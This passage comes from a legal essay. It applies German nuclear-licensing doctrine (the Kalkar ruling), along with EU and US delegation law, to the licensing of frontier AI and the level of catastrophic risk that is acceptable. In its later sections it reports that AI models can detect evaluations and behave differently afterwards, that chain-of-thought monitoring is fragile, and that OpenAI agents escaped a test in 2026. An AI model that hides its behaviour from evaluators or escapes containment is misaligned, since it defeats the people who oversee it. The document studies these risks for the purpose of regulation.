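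"Unreasonable risk" is as vague as "practical reason", but it would have worked in a similar way. A court could have asked whether a company had taken more risk than the law allowed, instead of whether it had followed its own document. The subject is not too technical for lawmakers to vote on, since two state legislatures were willing to adopt such a limit, though the governor stopped it in both states.

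### Washington: an accord and a proposed ban

Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk. On 29 September 2026 several companies and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

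An auditor can check whether a company follows a standard, and the accord may bring the companies under more scrutiny than SB 53 does. But no legislature took part in the accord, and a company can withdraw without breaking any statute. Under the Kalkar ruling, an agreement between a government and the industry could not replace parliament's fundamental decision on nuclear power.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would have Congress set the acceptable risk at zero for the systems it would ban. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason in November, describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

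As the headline indicates, the bill's scope is hard to define. A broad list of precursor traits would cover products that many millions of people already use, while a narrow one would let a company build something dangerous that doesn't match the list. The Bundestag had an easier task with the nuclear phase-out because nuclear power stations are easy to identify. The bill also lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

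### Essential elements in EU law

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union resembles the German essentiality doctrine. A European statute may let the Commission supplement or amend its "non-essential elements" through delegated acts, which are binding rules that don't go through the full legislative procedure. The legislature must settle the essential elements itself and define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power it delegates.

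The leading case is *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10). In 2010 the Council used a simplified procedure to adopt rules for border guards patrolling at sea, who could stop and search ships, arrest the people on board and take them to another country. The European Parliament sued, and the Court of Justice annulled the rules on 5 September 2012. It held that provisions are essential if adopting them requires political choices that belong to the legislature because they involve weighing conflicting interests. It also said that the guards' powers could interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. The case concerned an older form of delegation, but lawyers apply the same test under Article 290.

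Even a technical detail can be essential. Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, challenged a Commission rule that required vacuum cleaners' energy use to be tested with empty dust containers. The EU's General Court annulled the rule in 2018 because the legislature had wanted labels to show energy consumption during use, when the containers have dust in them.

The test matters for AI because Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to change the threshold of 10^25 operations by delegated act when it no longer reflects the state of the art. The Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter wanted the threshold updated. They had written the chapter for some 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

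Raising the figure to 10^26 would free many companies from the presumption that their models are dangerous, which looks like a political choice about who must take precautions. It would probably still be lawful, because the figure only creates a presumption, and a model with high-impact capabilities is covered however much computing power its developer used. The legislature also stated the threshold's purpose, and Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months. A court would have more reason to object if the Commission raised the figure so far that hardly any model was covered in practice, since the legislature clearly meant to regulate the most advanced ones.

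In California, a state department reviews the definition of a frontier model every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. Elected legislators therefore decide who is covered, but the law will be slower to adapt if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

How much danger the public must bear so that companies can develop AI is a more important choice than the computing threshold, and it fits the Court's description of a political choice very well. But Article 290 hardly applies, because the legislature didn't delegate that choice to the Commission. The legislature required providers to mitigate the risk, and the voluntary Code then let them set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Court's 1958 *Meroni* ruling limited the transfer of wide discretion to outside bodies, but the Commission can answer that it has transferred none,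 because it may still find a company's criteria inadequate.

Article 290 limits what the EU legislature may delegate in a statute. It doesn't require a statute on any particular danger, whereas the German duty to protect life may. The Parliament also can't start a statute alone, since almost every EU law begins with a proposal from the Commission.

### Delegation in the United States

The American Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let an agency make rules only if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test the Supreme Court set out in 1928. 1935 is the only year in which the Court has struck down statutes for lacking one.

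The US Supreme Court came closest to the Kalkar question in 1980, in a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. A statute told the labour secretary to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". The leading opinion held that the government had to show a significant risk before regulating. It said a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. Justice William Rehnquist thought the statute was invalid because Congress had to decide whether to accept some deaths when preventing them would cost too much, and it had used the word "feasible" to avoid deciding.

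Rehnquist's argument is close to the one the farmer at Hönnepel made about section 7, and it has had as little success. In 2001 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a statute under which the Environmental Protection Agency sets air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it upheld by six votes to three a programme that lets a regulator collect contributions from telecom companies to subsidise phone and internet access. The challengers had argued that Congress should have capped the amount. The majority held that the statute's wording limited it sufficiently without a numerical cap.

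Congress could therefore almost certainly pass an AI law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, setting a general standard of precaution for an agency to apply. The three dissenters in 2025 wanted a stricter test, so a future Court might be less permissive.

An agency that acts without a new law faces the major questions doctrine, which requires it to show clear authorisation from Congress when it claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the environmental agency from using an old provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity production away from coal. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held six to three that a 1977 emergency powers act didn't let the president impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the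 others relied on ordinary statutory interpretation.

The Federal Trade Commission probably lacks the power to decide how much catastrophic AI risk is acceptable. It can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and in October 2026 it demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. Punishing a company for misleading customers about safety is ordinary work for the agency. But if it used its authority over "unfair" practices to set a limit on catastrophic risk for every AI developer, or to stop the training of large models, judges would very likely ask where Congress had given it that power.

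The major questions doctrine and the German essentiality doctrine both send large decisions back to the elected legislature, but they have opposite effects when it does nothing. An American court that finds no clear authority for an agency's rule strikes it down, and the company carries on. In Germany, the state's duty to protect may require parliament to regulate the company. American federal law has no general equivalent of this duty. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers had known of the danger to a four-year-old boy whose father beat him until he suffered permanent brain damage, but the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe therefore can't rely on such a duty to make Congress legislate.

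## What would the Kalkar rules demand of a law on catastrophic AI risk?

Under the Kalkar rules, a parliament would have to vote on whether companies may build the most dangerous AI models. Officials would then have to refuse a licence for any such model unless they could treat its catastrophic harms as practically excluded. Both requirements, and most of the worked example below, are inferences from a ruling about a nuclear reactor.

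Christoph Bublitz and Christoph Winter's *In Dubio Pro Futura* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) focuses on courts instead. It proposes that when the law allows several answers and gives no reason to prefer any of them, judges should choose the one that best serves humanity's long-term interests. The dangers it considers include "unaligned artificial intelligence", meaning AI that doesn't share human aims.

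Their rule would probably not have changed the Kalkar ruling. The judges left the choice between forecasts about the breeder to parliament and the government, so the law did supply an answer. A judge applying the rule would also have to know which outcome is better for humanity. Supporters of the breeder expected it to provide almost unlimited energy, and supporters of AI expect it to cure diseases.

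### A licence for a frontier model

Suppose a developer wants to train a model that can do the work of skilled biologists and programmers, and then sell access to it. Suppose also that a German statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act forbids this without a licence. (In reality the Bundestag probably couldn't pass such a law alone, because the EU's AI Act already regulates these models for the whole Union.)

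Parliament would first have to make the fundamental decision to allow such models, because they could affect citizens' lives and rights at least as much as nuclear power, and the necessary rules on security and access would restrict developers and users. Funding the technology would probably not be enough. North Rhine-Westphalia argued in 1978 that parliament could also take political responsibility for breeders by funding them, but the Court relied on the Act itself.

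Parliament also would not have to show that the country needs the technology. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar I* (1978) records the contrary argument of the farmer at Hönnepel: if the same good can be produced in several ways, the legislature must rule out the more dangerous way unless the others are unworkable and the good is indispensable. Applied to AI, his principle would allow a general model only if narrower systems, such as one that only predicts protein shapes, could not provide the same benefits. The ruling doesn't require this test, but parliament could write it into an AI law.

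Most of the conditions in section 7 are easy to adapt to AI. The developer would have to be reliable, employ staff who understand the dangers, and guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The requirement for financial cover is harder to adapt, because the 2.5 billion euros required of a German reactor operator would cover little of the damage from an engineered epidemic.

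The timing of the licence would matter more than it did at Kalkar. A model acquires its dangerous abilities during training, so the developer would need a licence before the training run, just as a reactor operator needs permission before loading the fuel. To grant it, the authority would have to judge that the developer could probably operate the finished model safely. This is difficult because developers can predict a larger model's abilities much less reliably than engineers can calculate a reactor's behaviour from its design.

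Parliament could leave the technical requirements open by demanding every precaution necessary under the state of science and technology. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* similarly argues that legislators should focus more on outcomes to achieve or prevent than on model attributes such as parameter count. In the English extract of the Kalkar ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court acknowledges a drawback of this approach, since authorities and courts must make up the "regulatory deficit" that the legislature leaves.

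This standard could lead to a refusal even if the developer did everything it could. Suppose the evidence shows that a model able to help design a pathogen needs safeguards that determined users can't get around, but nobody knows how to build them. The authority would have to refuse the licence rather than accept the best filter available.

Since the Wyhl judgment, the precaution required in nuclear law has covered suspected dangers, so gaps in knowledge count against the applicant. Under the same rule, a developer could not rely on the argument that science has shown no need for such precaution. This alone might prevent any licence for the most capable models for some time.

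The power to refuse a licence to an applicant who meets every condition would be harder to justify in AI law than in nuclear law. AI's dangers are new, as nuclear dangers were, but a developer owns its computers, while a reactor operator only has a right to use its fissile material. A court might well hold that a developer who meets the conditions has a right to a licence.

### Could a risk of several per cent be residual?

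Officials may license a plant despite its residual risk because they can treat the harm as practically excluded. Many AI researchers do not consider an AI catastrophe practically excluded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction.

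*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about nearer-term events. They argued with one another for months before giving their final estimates.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
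| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans are unable to control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
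| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |

Individual answers varied much more than the medians suggest. In the 2023 survey, the average estimates were 14 to 19 per cent. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Both studies are also several years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

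Safety limits usually apply to a year or an hour, so comparing them with these estimates requires a conversion. The researchers' median, a 5 per cent chance over 100 years, is about 1 in 2,000 a year if spread evenly. If the catastrophe killed everyone, this would also be each person's yearly risk of dying in it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. The researchers' median is five times the upper limit. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction, about 1 in 20,000 a year, falls between the two limits.

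But a limit on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people die together, while under the Kalkar rule the tolerable chance shrinks as the harm grows. If a country accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, and the limit falls in proportion to the harm, the limit for an accident that kills 8 billion is 1 in 800 billion per year. Even the superforecasters' estimate is about 40 million times higher. No test could confirm such a small probability, so an authority would have to rely on practical reason to decide whether it could exclude the harm.

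A developer can answer that none of these percentages is a measurement. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so there is no observed frequency to base them on. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a participant in a public consultation who said that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

The surveys support this reply. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave a median twice as high. In the tournament, the specialists' median for extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters' after months of argument. The 2023 survey had a response rate of only about 15 per cent, and being good at building AI doesn't prove that someone can predict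 events decades away.

These are good reasons not to treat 5 per cent as the true risk, but they don't show that the harm is practically excluded, which the authority would have to establish. Physicists could answer the warning about the Large Hadron Collider with well-tested theories. No comparable theory rules out an AI catastrophe, and a large part of the AI research field considers one possible.

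The collider judges required anyone warning of harm to give a coherent and testable account of how it would occur. The warning that a model could help a novice produce a known pathogen meets this requirement, since experimenters can compare the laboratory work of people with and without the model. The warning that a model could escape human control and eventually kill everyone can be coherent too, but experimenters can safely test only the early steps. A court might therefore accept the pathogen warning more readily, although the possible harm is smaller.

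An authority that classified every AI catastrophe as residual risk today would have to explain why so many specialists are wrong, and it would lack the science to do so. Individual models may still be safe enough to license, because the surveys cover the risk from all the AI that anyone will build, and most models may add almost nothing to that risk. If developers built 500 frontier models in a century and each contributed equally to the 5 per cent, each would add about 1 in 10,000.

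Judging models one at a time therefore creates the same problem as judging reactors one at a time. Ziosi and colleagues describe a practice that would make it worse. Many developers measure "marginal" risk, the risk their model adds to a baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If every new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, the absolute risk can rise without anyone noticing. A parliament following the Kalkar rules could prevent this by limiting the number or power of models, much as the 2002 phase-out law limited the number of reactors and their output.

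### Building in the next vote

The duty to revisit a law would be a weak safeguard against AI risk. It covers only developments that parliament could not foresee. A parliament legislating on AI knows that the technology will change quickly, so the government could always argue that the latest change was foreseeable.

The Bundestag's resolution of December 1978 is a better example, because it tied the next vote to a specific event, the start-up of the reactor. An AI law could require a new vote before anyone trains a model that can do AI research without human help. Parliament would also have to vote sooner than it did on Kalkar. The reactor took twelve years to build, while a developer can release several generations of models within one four-year term.

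Officials can also act without waiting for a vote, which is an argument for leaving these decisions to them. The German Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar argument in its climate decision, *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). Citing Kalkar, the judges agreed that statutes can hamper the protection of rights where knowledge changes constantly. But they rejected this as an objection to setting emission totals by statute, because the task there was to create a framework that would make later protection possible. By analogy, parliament could define the AI abilities that require a new vote and leave officials to update the precautions.

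### Where the comparison with a reactor fails

People may generally build AI unless a law forbids it, so the Kalkar rules for licences don't apply to AI until parliament creates a licensing system. The duty to protect life is a better constitutional argument for a licensing statute than the essentiality doctrine.

A reactor also has one site and one operator, whereas other companies can adapt an AI model and build it into their own products. Ziosi and colleagues observe that this blurs the line between a system's producers and its users. A law would have to specify who needs the licence after each change. If the developer has published the weights, withdrawing its licence won't remove the copies that others already have.

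#### No settled science to refer to

Nuclear officials can apply the phrase "state of science and technology" because they can consult established physics, engineering calculations and decades of technical rules. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments set out to define thresholds at which AI risks become severe without adequate safeguards, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that no set of thresholds is universally accepted.

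One problem with testing an AI model's abilities is that, unlike a pump in a nuclear plant, the model might behave well during a test it recognises and differently afterwards. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave AI models a thousand prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans.

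Developers can also monitor models in use by reading the reasoning that many models write before answering. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended this method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) but called it fragile, because new ways of training may produce models whose written reasoning no longer reveals what they are doing. An authority could therefore license a model because of a safeguard that stops working in the next version.

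The nuclear standard is still usable with such gaps, but they make it stricter, because an authority must assume the worse case when it doesn't know. It is doubtful that parliament would want that. In 1959 it chose the strict formula for a technology that engineers broadly understood, and it could reasonably expect them to meet the standard.

#### A test that can itself do harm

The Kalkar judges let parliament wait before examining a breeder industry because the SNR-300 was only a prototype. The federal government had argued that if section 7 was too vague for commercial breeders, the judges should at least interpret it as allowing a prototype, and parliament could pass a further law before industry used the technology. The Court didn't need this narrower solution, but a similar one might suit AI. Parliament could allow developers to train and study models in secure facilities, and it could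 decide about their release later.

This would work only if the study itself were safe. North Rhine-Westphalia argued that one or two demonstration breeders would involve so little plutonium that officials could control it. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in summer 2026 caused no catastrophe, but a more capable model might. Deciding to run the test would then mean accepting some of the danger it is meant to measure.

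AI can also go from prototype to wide use much faster than reactors could. After the SNR-300, Germany would have needed decades and billions of marks to build a hundred breeders, whereas a developer can copy a trained model at once and run it for millions of users. Smaller models are more like prototypes, because researchers can learn from them at lower risk, but they may lack the abilities that make larger ones dangerous.

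#### Danger from abroad

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so a German licensing law could control whether they sell a model in Germany but not whether they train it. A catastrophe that began in California could still kill people in Germany. Refusing a licence might protect nobody while depriving the country of the model's benefits.

The German Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar excuse in the climate case. It held that although no state can solve climate change alone, Germany must still act and work for international solutions, and may not use other countries' emissions to justify inaction. These obligations come from Article 20a of the Basic Law, which protects the environment, so extending them to AI is an inference. The inference is plausible for the duty to seek international agreements, because the right to life also requires the state to protect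 against dangers that people abroad create.

The comparison is weaker for domestic action. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that Germany avoids emitting slightly reduces the global total, even if other countries do nothing, but stopping one German developer might not reduce the chance of a catastrophe at all if a foreign competitor trains the same kind of model a month later.

German decisions can also endanger people in other countries. The farmer warned that companies would export breeders and that states without nuclear weapons could use the plutonium to make bombs. In the climate case, people from Bangladesh and Nepal asked Germany to protect them. The Court left open whether Germany had a duty to do so and found that, even if it did, it had not violated that duty. With AI, most of the people at risk would have no vote in Germany and perhaps no legal claim against it.

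#### Freedom of research

Article 5(3) of the Basic Law protects research and contains no clause allowing statutes to restrict it. Parliament may still limit research to protect other constitutional values, such as human life. But it would need convincing reasons to stop a university from training a model, especially if the project was meant to make AI safer.

A ban on training powerful models poses a practical problem as well as a legal one. Researchers can't fully learn how to control such models without studying some, so a ban might delay the precautions that a licence would require. An exception for safety research would be easy to abuse, since the same experiment can improve both a model's safety and its abilities. A licence with conditions on the facility, the size of the experiment and its security would restrict research less than a ban, and officials could check compliance more easily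 than they could judge a researcher's intentions.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

The case for expert bodies rests on their knowledge and on experience in other fields. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, which compares AI with the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries, reports that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in those industries. Under the American aviation rules cited by Ziosi and colleagues, for example, a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than 1 in a billion per flight hour, a figure no parliament could work out in a debate.

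Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define how much AI risk is acceptable. For now, they want companies to base decisions mainly on what a model can do, because estimates of risk are too unreliable. This is sensible advice for companies, but it doesn't resolve the question of legitimacy, because somebody still has to decide which abilities are too dangerous, and that decision implies a view about risk.

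*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would give private organisations a larger role. Private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify developers who chose to take part, and those developers would face less liability when customers misuse their models. Such bodies could probably hire specialists and change their rules faster than a ministry. But they would compete for the companies they certify, and victims of misuse might lose a claim to compensation without having agreed to the risk.

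The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an objection to letting technical standards bodies or large technology companies decide when a risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. It is unclear whether they have the political legitimacy or the human rights expertise to do so.

Specialists don't want AI companies to set thresholds alone. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies alone should set thresholds had the lowest average, −1.43. The same statement about governments averaged −0.42. The experts agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds (1.56).

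Another survey from 2024, cited in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that between 51 and 78 per cent of experts wanted third parties to set thresholds for intolerable risk. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer no points for how it defined the risk it would tolerate, because there was no evidence that it had asked the public or regulators what they found acceptable.

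These surveys record what specialists prefer, which doesn't determine who has the right to decide. The Kalkar division of work between lawmakers and an expert agency suits AI reasonably well, but parliament should probably go further than it did in 1959 and state how much catastrophic risk it will accept from all AI models combined. Although the number would be uncertain, the agency could use it to judge how cautious to be, and voters could see how much risk their representatives had accepted.

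The objection that a majority can impose a risk that falls mainly on others is weaker for AI than it was at Kalkar. Most German voters lived far from the reactor, but an AI catastrophe could kill them as easily as anyone else, so they have good reason to be careful. But people abroad and later generations would also be in danger, and they have no vote.

Others hold that no majority may authorise even a small chance of killing everyone, because voters can't give away another person's right to life. The argument is stronger for extinction than for a reactor accident, because majority rule is usually defended on the grounds that a later majority can correct a mistake, and extinction would leave nobody to correct it.

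German law partly supports them. Under the collider decision, harm of "apocalyptic" extent must be practically excluded, and the Kalkar judges held that a statute can be unconstitutional if carrying it out would seriously endanger fundamental rights. A Bundestag majority therefore probably couldn't pass a law that openly accepted a 5 per cent chance of extinction. It could accept only the uncertainty that remains after officials have reasonably excluded the harm. But in the missile judgment of 1984, the Court let the government take foreign policy decisions on which the country's survival might depend. A government that built a dangerous model with an ally for military purposes might rely on that judgment.

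An absolute ban on authorising catastrophic risks is hard to apply because nobody can prove that any choice is free of them. A country that refuses advanced AI might lack a vaccine that AI would have helped develop in a future pandemic. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would save a million lives in its first year but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. The expected deaths from releasing it are 800,000, fewer than the lives saved. Someone who counts only expected deaths would release it, while someone who gives extra weight to the loss of all future generations would not.

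The example assumes that the only alternative to releasing the model now is losing its benefits. If a year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, expected deaths would fall by 720,000, but a million people would die during the wait. If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 and also fell tenfold, the delay would avoid 7.2 million expected deaths. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger if the risk is anywhere near the percentages in the surveys.

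They also need restraint to be possible. Developers often say that if they don't build a dangerous model, somebody else will. But *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned, although many at the time thought their development inevitable. Germany likewise did without the fast breeder, which its supporters once considered indispensable. However, West Germany could remove most of the danger from its own breeders by acting alone, whereas a country that gives up advanced AI alone remains exposed to everyone else's.
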